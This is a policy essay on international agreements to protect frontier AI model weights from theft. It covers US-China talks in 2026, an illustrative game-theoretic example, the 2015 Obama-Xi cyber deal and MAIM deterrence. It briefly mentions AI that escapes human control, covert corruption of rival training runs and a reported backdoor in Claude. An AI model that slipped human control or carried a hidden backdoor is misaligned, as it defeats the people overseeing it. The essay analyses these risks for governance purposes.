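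Heiding and Inglis describe an earlier campaign in which Chinese operators used Anthropic's models against about 30 companies, agencies and institutions. Anthropic announced the campaign in 2025, but it could detect the misuse only because the operators were using its own service.

Countries without a frontier developer are exposed to such attacks and can do little to make the models more secure. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that cyber defence will take years to catch up with AI threats and that middle powers "cannot pre-emptively regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis". It recommends that they coordinate, and sees the alarm over Mythos as a rare opportunity to do so. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argued more generally that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because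 AI products and the effects of misuse both cross borders.

A theft may not harm every state equally, however. A terrorist group may hate one government far more than another. Some governments tolerate criminal hackers who attack only foreigners, and might not count a theft by those hackers as a loss. The argument is strongest for thieves whom every party fears, so negotiators would be wise to discuss those thieves first.

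### Why a state acting alone may do too little

International cooperation is slow and expensive, and some problems justify it more than others. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four factors that give states a reason to govern an issue together: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. It applies these factors to nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international work on oversight of computing providers, content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

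The security of models against theft is not one of the nine areas, so the ratings are not evidence for or against an agreement on it. Other plans do include it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty that would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and require audits of developers' information security, models and governance. The four factors can still be applied to theft directly.

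The most direct reason self-interest isn't enough is that governments leave cross-border externalities, the effects on other countries, out of their calculations. An American official deciding how strictly to regulate a developer will think about American hospitals and power stations. If a stolen model would do half its damage abroad, the official will count only half the benefit of preventing the theft and may reject a measure that would be worthwhile for all countries taken together.

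Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. The Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the paper, links it to a country's competitive position. Strict security slows research, and a government may fear that its companies will fall behind competitors that skip it. A frontier developer can't easily move its staff to another country, but it can keep copies of its weights in a data centre abroad. Thieves can also exploit differences in security by giving up on a well-guarded company and trying one elsewhere.

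Few governments have staff who can test a company's defences as a leading intelligence service would, and a country that hosts a large data centre may have none. An agreement could provide training and shared inspectors. States would accept this help more readily from a friendly state than from a rival, since those who provide it also learn where the recipient's defences are weak.

Interoperability means that different countries' rules fit together. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. If other countries defined such an incident in the same way, they could compare reports and spot a thief who was targeting one company after another. Shared warnings are also useful because developers in many countries rely on the same suppliers,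 so a flaw that one finds may matter to all of them. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw that would have let attackers run malware on a server belonging to Nvidia, whose AI chips are the most widely used in the world, and possibly steal model weights.

A common incident form or a technical standard would deliver most of these last benefits without placing a duty on states. The case for a duty rests mainly on cross-border harm and worry about competitors. The low or mixed rating for chip distribution counts against that case, because chips, like model weights, are something a leading state wants to keep from its rival and the rival wants to get.

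### An illustrative calculation

A small example shows when an agreement would add something. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose two states each have one frontier developer. Securing a developer costs its home state 10 and cuts the chance that a third party steals from that developer by 20 percentage points. Each theft costs each state 40, whichever developer is robbed. A state that secures its own developer avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so neither state would act alone. If both act, each gains 8 from its own measures and 8 from the other's, for a total of 16 at a cost of 10.

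| Net result for one state | The other state secures | The other state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It secures | 16 − 10 = 6 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| It does nothing | 8 | 0 |

Each state is better off by 2 if it does nothing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer both acting to neither acting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could help get both states to act, but each would still gain 2 by breaking its promise unnoticed.

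The dilemma arises only when the damage to each state from a theft is between 25 and 50. If the damage were higher, each state would secure its developer without an agreement, and if it were lower, security would not be worth the money even if both states acted. So an alarming forecast of the damage can weaken the case for an agreement, because a government that believed the forecast should secure its developer without waiting for one.

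The incentives change if thieves switch to the less secure developer. Suppose only one state secures its developer, and half of the thefts this prevents take place at the other developer instead. Each state then gains only 4. If both secure their developers, thieves have no easier target, and each state gains 16 as before. A state whose counterpart has already acted can therefore add 12 to its gains by spending 10. It would want to keep its promise as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so the agreement would serve mainly to reassure each state that the other will act.

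So far the two states have been equals who don't steal from each other. Now suppose that one leads, that each might steal from the other, that security also cuts the chance of such a theft by 20 percentage points, and that thieves no longer switch targets. The leader would lose 60 if the follower stole its model, so security is worth 8 + 12 = 20 to the leader. That is twice what it costs, so the leader invests in security on its own. The follower would lose only 5 if the leader stole from it, so security is worth 8 + 1 = 9 to the follower, 1 less than it costs.

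| Developer that becomes secure | Net result for the leader | Net result for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's | 8 + 12 − 10 = 10 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| The follower's | 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 | 8 + 1 − 10 = −1 |

The leader would secure its own developer even without an agreement, so what it gains from one is the follower's security, which is worth 7.2 to it. It avoids 8 in harm from third-party theft but loses 0.8 by giving up some of its own spying, where each theft is worth 4. A transfer from the leader to the follower worth between 1 and 7.2 would leave both states better off than having no deal. The transfer could take the form of technical help, trade concessions or access to technology.

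When the leader secures its developer, the follower gains 8 because third parties steal less from the leader. But if a successful theft from the leader would be worth 50 to the follower, the follower also loses 10 in expected gains from its own theft, which leaves it worse off. In this example, the claim that each state gains if all of them secure their developers is therefore false unless the leader pays the follower. Without a payment, the follower ends up 3 below where it would be if neither state had acted.

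The bargain also depends on how much harm a theft of the follower's models would do. They are weaker than the leader's, so stealing them may do less harm. If the harm to each state were 20 instead of 40, the follower would need a payment of at least 5 to sign, but its security would be worth only 3.2 to the leader, so no payment could satisfy both.

As the follower catches up, it would lose more from a theft by the leader. Once that loss exceeded 10, the follower would secure its developer without any payment. But stealing its models would also become more valuable to the leader. If the follower still needed a payment of 1, and each theft were worth more than 35 to the leader, the leader would rather leave the follower's developer exposed.

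The example also implies that a leading state will secure its developers without being asked, but the United States has not passed a federal law that does so. One possible explanation is that companies would pay most of the cost and oppose the law, while the government and the public would bear much of the loss from a theft. Another is that officials doubt the danger or expect companies to deal with it themselves. In either case, a government can fail to act on its apparent interest, and it may also fail to do so when another state offers it an agreement.

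### What governments did in 2026

In November 2023, before the current talks, 18 countries including the United States and Britain published a 20-page document urging companies to make AI systems "secure by design". A US official described it as the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors, according to GigaLaw's *U.S., Other Countries Unveil International Agreement for AI Security* (2023). The countries set out what companies should do but did not promise one another to make them do it.

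Bessent came closest to the self-interest argument on 14 May 2026, when he announced the protocol on keeping models from non-state actors. Both governments can fear a terrorist group with a frontier model even if they don't trust each other. He also told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In the terms of the example, he was speaking as a leader who wanted the follower's help against third parties but did not intend to give up his advantage.

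His phrase "get a hold of" could mean stealing a model, downloading an open-weight one, or buying access under a false name. Semafor reported that opinion in Washington on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Some saw value in a channel while remaining wary of China, and others thought it could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

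The same concern came up again in late August, when Bessent previewed an agenda for the next round that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the preparations. The United States had also floated the idea that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, which would have placed only a very loose obligation on the companies.

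China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions of its own, which observers took as a signal from Beijing. The talks should separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. Theft by terrorists would easily count as a security threat. But Beijing might see theft by a Chinese competitor, which the leader in the example fears most, as technological competition.

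The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks between the United States and China require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. It reasons that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, that a rogue AI could threaten its rule, and that the party probably fears American models more than its own. This argument concerns the loss of human control over AI, where neither government gains from the other's failure. One government may, however, gain from the other's failure to prevent theft.

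On 20 September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent announced the next day that they had formalised a dialogue and wanted a line for reporting incidents. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that the next step would be shared protocols on critical threats, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons by non-state actors.

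Trump and Xi confirmed part of this in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that a White House fact sheet announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the president's preferred term for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry also announced both. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The theft of a model could be such an incident, but neither government has said so.

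Trump also told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. A duty to secure models would not require either state to share them, so a leader who wants to keep his country's advantage could accept it. But each state would have to be somewhat open about its defences for the other to believe it was complying.

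By November the published plans had moved towards other subjects. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly but doesn't specify what the guardrails are. China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control,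 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions a commitment to protect developers against theft. The two governments have so far agreed on things that require little of them: a telephone line, further talks and a restraint on military AI that each may have wanted anyway. Securing a developer is much more demanding. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. After that, it seems less likely, at least for now, that Washington would offer China access to technology in return for securing its developers.

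Both governments have taken costly steps on their own to control who gets their models. The Center for American Progress reports that the US export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) says US officials acted partly because they suspected that entities in China could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure, and that China's leaders likewise fear American attacks on Chinese networks.

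These controls are evidence that Washington sees foreign access to a frontier model as a serious loss, since it was willing to interrupt an American company's business to prevent it. But they may also have made American promises less valuable. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* criticises the restrictions for undermining US cybersecurity and calls for a strategy that keeps allies' support. MacCarthy calls the controls a "kill switch" and thinks other countries will now hesitate to rely on American models alone. If Washington offered a follower such access in return for better security, the follower would have the same worry, because it would pay for the security immediately and could lose the access suddenly.

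China moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when its commerce ministry published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that language models officials judge "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told them that Beijing increasingly views the cyber capabilities of its models as strategic assets. Alibaba has already released the latest version of its main model but withheld the weights.

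If the draft becomes law, China will have more to lose from theft than the follower in the example. A foreign thief who copied a restricted model would defeat the ban just as an illegal sale would, so the Chinese government would have its own reason to ask how well Chinese developers protect their weights.

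## The case that rivals would refuse or cheat

Sceptics expect rival governments to refuse an agreement or quietly break it, because the states whose participation matters most also run the intelligence services that developers fear most. China may soon have models that it wants to protect for its own sake, but it could do so without promising the United States anything. Most of the sceptics' objections apply more strongly to a ban on stealing other countries' models than to a duty to secure one's own.

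### The likely signatories are also the likely thieves

A state whose developers are behind can catch up much more cheaply by stealing a model than by training one. It would lose that option if every leading developer became secure, so sceptics see no reason for it to help make them secure.

The country leading in AI also has spies. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither the United States nor China is likely to give them up. He was writing about how states use AI, but a government that values hacking this highly is also unlikely to order its hackers to leave foreign AI developers alone. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, cites a June press report that the US National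 Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen of the company's engineers were working at the agency.

The reply is that an agreement can require AI developers to meet security standards without requiring governments to stop spying. Many governments already spy abroad while hunting for foreign spies at home.

The reply removes the need for a promise that neither side would keep, but the follower still loses something. If the defences work, its spies will fail more often, even if the agreement allows them to keep trying. Whether that is a reason to refuse depends on what the leader would do without an agreement. If the United States were going to secure its developers anyway, China would lose the same opportunities whether or not it signed. But if Congress would act only to fulfil an agreement, signing would help protect American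 developers that China could otherwise have spied on more easily. The objection is therefore strongest while the United States has no federal security law, and would be much weaker if Congress passed one.

In the earlier worked example, the leader could compensate the follower, for instance with access to technology. A recent case suggests that China may not want this kind of compensation. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China and took a 25 per cent cut of the proceeds. According to Khalid, Beijing then told customs agents not to admit the chips and told domestic firms to hold their orders. Khalid concludes that China will not trade away technological self-sufficiency. Refusing one chip doesn't prove that, since Beijing might accept a better chip or a more reliable supply, but it makes the bargain less plausible.

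A state that signed could still cheat by passing a strict law and not enforcing it. It would save money and its researchers could work faster and with less inconvenience, but its own models would be easier for the other side's spies to steal. That makes the incentive to cheat weaker than under an arms treaty, where a country that cheats gains weapons. The incentive is strongest for a state whose models are hardly worth stealing.

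Intelligence agencies are also tempted to keep secret any flaws they discover in software that developers everywhere use, so they can exploit them to break into foreign companies. Telling the software's maker about a flaw would protect their own country's companies along with everyone else's. A duty to secure would give agencies a reason to disclose flaws, but other governments would rarely find out if they didn't.

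### What followed the 2015 promise not to steal

The closest precedent for a ban on stealing is the commitment on commercial hacking that Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. The US government had been pressing China for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial cyber-espionage. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks, and by September newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

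When the two leaders met, their governments issued separate statements rather than a joint text. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Tale of Two Documents* calls the statements "unilateral but coordinated", and their wording on this subject was almost the same. In both the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), the governments commit not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial ...".

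Each of these phrases limited the promise. "Cyber-enabled" left out theft by bribed employees and planted recruits. The Chinese list does, however, include a broader statement that states should not misappropriate trade secrets to help their companies. "Knowingly" let a government blame freelance hackers. The clause about intent left both sides free to hack companies for military or political purposes.

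The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, but when Obama announced the "common understanding", he separately warned that the United States would impose sanctions on Chinese hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). The commitment did not require either country to improve its own companies' defences.

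The best-known evidence on compliance comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests, and counted 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), private security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

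But FireEye found that the fall had begun in mid-2014 and was already well under way when the deal was made more than a year later. There was a further dip shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought the Chinese side might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. It attributed the longer decline to Xi's military reorganisation and anti-corruption campaign, public exposure of Chinese hacking groups, and American indictments and threats of sanctions.

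The hacking also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American high-technology company, probably to copy them out of its network.

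The navigation files show why it was hard to tell whether China had broken its promise, which depended on the intentions behind a theft. Such software can guide a missile or a delivery van, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify thefts of this kind without knowing what the thief did with the data. FireEye could also count only the break-ins that its customers, investigators and sensors revealed.

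The counts may also have fallen because the hackers had become harder to detect. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that many observers believed the groups had cut back on conspicuous activity. Greg Austin, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, thought China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers took large amounts of data and sorted through it later, to more precise theft. The old method may have inflated the number of apparently commercial thefts, because hackers looking for a design would also take the price list. If Austin was right, the count could have fallen sharply while the amount China obtained fell much less.

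The American government judged China more harshly as relations worsened. In August 2017 the US Trade Representative, the office that handles trade disputes, opened an investigation into Chinese practices on technology and intellectual property. Its findings, published in March 2018, included a claim that China had violated the 2015 agreement. The State Department was more cautious. In July 2018 it said it was "monitoring" China's adherence and might pursue further dialogue, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. FreightWaves' *USTR* reported that in a November update, the trade office said Chinese cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March.

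The trade office was making the case for tariffs, so it had a reason to judge China harshly. Security companies see only some of the break-ins and would miss most thieves who had learned to hide. The visible hacking of companies did fall to a low level around the time of the promise, but supporters of such agreements can't show that the promise caused the fall. Within three years, part of the US government considered the promise broken. The threat of sanctions may have reduced the hacking more than the text did, in which case a similar ban would last only as long as the threat remained credible.

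The clause about intent would also seriously weaken any similar ban covering frontier models. A model that writes software for a company can also help an army find flaws in enemy networks. Under the 2015 wording, a Chinese or American intelligence service could take the weights for military use and claim to have kept its government's promise, even if a domestic company benefited later. Negotiators could drop the clause and forbid the theft of frontier models for any purpose, but they would then be asking both governments to give up espionage that they consider a normal part of national defence. The Obama administration did not try to do that in 2015.

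All this evidence is about bans on stealing. A duty to secure one's own systems, by contrast, doesn't rely on the thief's good faith. A company that had improved its defences during the lull in hacking after 2015 would still have had them when the hacking picked up again, whatever the Chinese government had intended. But the pressure that may have worked in 2015 would be hard to use to enforce such a duty, because Washington could hardly threaten Chinese companies with sanctions for having weak security.

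### The fear of a hidden project

Another objection is that good security could make the rivalry between states more dangerous, because measures that keep thieves out of a laboratory also keep a worried rival from seeing what happens inside. The argument draws on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

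Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that built superintelligence first might use it to dominate all others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In their view, rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would act to prevent it. AI projects are easy to disrupt. A rival could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, hack the data centre or its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A state that expects such a response will hesitate to bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is said to have restrained the nuclear powers.

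To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They warn against a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project because China would notice it and respond.

In the same strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also call for non-proliferation. They want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as the nuclear powers do with fissile material. Rival states would share this interest. The strategy therefore requires laboratories to keep terrorists out while leaving their projects exposed to rival governments.

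The two aims are compatible in theory. A standard set at SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminals and terrorists, would keep out most of the thieves that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about while leaving the leading intelligence services a way in.

But this compatibility may not last. As AI models make hacking cheaper, a developer will need defences closer to SL4 or SL5 to stop criminals and terrorists. A state that stole a model might also give it to a terrorist group, or guard its copy so badly that the group gets hold of it. As non-state thieves become more capable, it will be harder to shut them out while remaining vulnerable to foreign governments.

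To threaten a project, a rival must know roughly how far the project has got and be able to disrupt it, but it doesn't need a copy of the weights. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and shows up clearly in satellite images, however well the files inside are guarded. But satellites can't show what the developer is training or how well the training is going. To learn that, a rival has to read messages, recruit staff or get into the network, and defences against theft would also stop much of this spying.

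Strong security could also lead a rival that is frightened enough to act to choose a more violent attack. If the weights sit on an isolated network with vetted staff, the rival first loses covert options, such as spying on a training run or corrupting it, but it can still attack the power supply or the building. The possibility of theft can also make such an attack less likely, since a state that expects to obtain a copy of its rival's best model has less need to destroy it. SL3 would weaken that expectation, and SL5 would remove it.

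But an insecure project has its own dangers. A leader that expects its model to be stolen may rush to use its advantage while it lasts. If a rival steals the model, two governments will have a dangerous system instead of one, and the second may take less care with it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would presumably accept that risk between states in return for the restraint that comes from being vulnerable, but the trade makes sense only if MAIM would work.

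Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Chips and data centres are visible, but an important advance may come from a new method that needs no new facilities. A state could miss the moment to act, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025), question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence is meant to stop a rival from using weapons it already has, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on something the rival is still building. That is closer to preventive war, and it is much harder to agree on when a rival has crossed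 the line.

If Arnold is right that rivals already see too little to judge each other's progress, keeping developers insecure will not give them a reliable view, so better defences would sacrifice less visibility than the objection to security suggests. But governments that already see too little have good reason to dislike an agreement that would leave them seeing less. They might accept stronger defences more readily if each told the others something about its largest projects, such as their location and the computing power they use. This would give up some secrecy while keeping the weights secure, but the governments would still need a way to check what they were told.

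### Who pays in lost speed

Security also slows research, because the strictest measures keep teams apart and make staff wait for clearances. Each side may fear accepting this delay while the other secretly carries on as before.

A simple calculation illustrates this fear. Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead and strict security slows a developer by 10 per cent. Both numbers are illustrative, though the first is close to the estimate given earlier of how far China is behind the American frontier. In a year, a developer with strict security does the equivalent of 10.8 months of work at the old pace, while one without it does 12.

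| Who adopts strict security | Leader's advantage after a year, in months of work at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8 |
| Only the leader | 6.8 |
| Only the follower | 9.2 |
| Both | 8 |

If the leader acts alone, it loses 1.2 months of its advantage, but if its rival also acts, the advantage stays the same and both progress more slowly. An agreement that got both to act would therefore remove the competitive loss but still delay any benefits from AI.

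The leader may still have reason to adopt the measures first. Suppose a successful theft would wipe out its whole 8-month advantage. Security that cut the chance of such a theft by 15 percentage points over the year would save an expected 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 months, the same amount of time the leader would lose if the measures slowed its research by 10 per cent. If they prevent more theft or slow research less, the leader comes out ahead even if its rival does nothing. The follower has more reason to fear acting alone, because it has less to lose from theft and would fall further behind.

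An equal slowdown may also seem unfair to the follower. If both developers slow down, the 8 months of work the follower has to make up will take nearly 9 months. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Chinese officials could describe a shared slowdown as an American plan to stay ahead, and they would be at least partly right about its effect.

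The same rule can also cost the two countries different amounts. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to guard them after release, so it would pay for security for less time than an American company that keeps its models private. Sceptics in Washington would object to this difference, and sceptics in Beijing to the widening delay. Developers in countries outside the agreement would gain from both the cost and the delay.

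People who want AI to advance more slowly would count some of the delay as a benefit, but even they may not want to slow down alone. Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in a September 2026 essay that also warned that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. Someone who holds both views would accept a burden shared with rivals much more readily than one his own company carries alone.

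Companies would be tempted to cheat on this part of the agreement, because skipping a security measure saves time immediately, while the theft it is meant to prevent may never happen. A company under pressure to release a model would notice the time saved every week, and its government might prefer not to check its compliance closely.

### Accusations and sanctions in 2026

Governments that trusted each other could perhaps work through these difficulties, but in the summer and autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese governments were publicly accusing each other of bad faith over AI.

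The US government accuses Chinese companies of stealing from American developers. In July, the White House accused Moonshot AI of distillation. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness".

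China called the accusation of theft "groundless" and portrays it as a way of holding back a competitor. When Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry criticised such proposals as double standards and AI hegemonism, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. By 18 September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

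China has made accusations of its own. According to Xiao, its National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Each country now treats the other's AI products as a possible security threat.

Khalid wrote in mid-September that the Trump administration had published no proof of its charge against Moonshot, which says its latest model is its own design. Whoever is right, the main American accusations are about distillation, which better protection for weights would not prevent. The word "theft" could therefore cause trouble in a negotiation. If an agreement counted distillation as theft, Beijing would see that as an attempt to make it admit the charge. If it didn't, critics in Washington would complain that the agreement ignored the main accusation against Chinese companies.

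Khalid fears that this grievance could damage talks on problems the two governments share, such as AI-directed cyberattacks. So far, the talks have continued. Twelve days after the agencies made their accusation, Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York and agreed to continue the dialogue on AI. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that more sensitive issues such as distillation could wait for later meetings. The governments have shown that they can talk while accusing each other, but not that they can make promises that require sacrifice.

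Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the proposed alert system for AI incidents requires the two sides only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. A duty to secure against theft by terrorist groups could rest on the same basis. But that duty would demand far more than an alert system, and even simple arrangements have failed in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

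Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, criticises Washington for expanding sanctions and export controls while saying it wants to discuss shared risks, and Beijing for calling for technical engagement without publishing a clear agenda. Xiao recommends that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, and that both tone down their language about rivalry. Tsinghua published the article on 3 September, five days before the three US agencies made their accusation.

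Xiao, like Bessent, considers the misuse of AI by non-state actors the most promising place to start. The suggestions include a list of infrastructure that neither side's AI should attack, voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, and joint work against fraud and deepfakes. None would have governments make their developers guard their models against theft.

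## The case for starting with allies and buyers

By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not promised each other to secure any model. But dozens of countries friendlier to the United States want American chips and models, so some proposals for spreading security standards start with them and leave China for later.

These proposals rely on conditions of supply, the security requirements that a buyer country accepts in return for chips, models or market access. The supplier sets a standard and delivers once the buyer has shown that it complies. If the buyer later breaks the terms, the supplier withholds the next delivery. In the earlier worked example, the follower would secure its developer only if the leader gave it something in return, and here the supplier can offer something the buyer is already asking for.

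The threat to stop supplying works better for some goods than for others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that the most advanced AI chips are hard to stockpile, because newer ones overtake them within years or even months. A supplier can act even faster when the model runs on its own computers, by cutting off the buyer's access. But if a thief steals the buyer's copy of the weights, ending deliveries won't bring it back.

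### Proposals for a club of states

Belfield's plan begins with each country regulating its own frontier developers. At first, developers would only have to tell their government how they protect their weights. Later they would have to meet stricter written standards. For these, Belfield points to RAND's security levels, with intelligence agencies helping at SL4 and SL5. An international agency would turn the national rules into a common standard and check that countries applied it.

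A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply, because its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which puts a similar condition on nuclear exports. Belfield thinks a small group could run the chip agreement, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Once these countries had imposed costly rules on their own developers, they would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercut them by imposing none.

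The members could also require chips to have features that make models harder to steal, such as secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive data from the rest of the machine. Another feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a cryptographic certificate. The supplier could then disable chips it had already delivered, which would make its threat much stronger.

Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and Western companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. On security it comes second to the national project, which can set strict rules for staff, buildings and networks. These rankings are one researcher's judgement,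 but the security ranking is plausible, since adding partners would give more people in more places access.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing standards through access to markets as well as chips. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. To be certified, a country might have to write these penalties into its own law. Reluctant governments can usually delay punishing a violator because it takes a joint decision, but under this rule the penalty would apply unless governments jointly decided against it.

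Trager and colleagues ask for less on security than Belfield does. They leave the standards to later negotiation and mention the copying of private models as one risk among many. They pay more attention to leaks from the scheme itself. National regulators would deal with the companies, so that no state could use an international inspection to get at a developer's technology. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude a model that an army or intelligence service built for itself.

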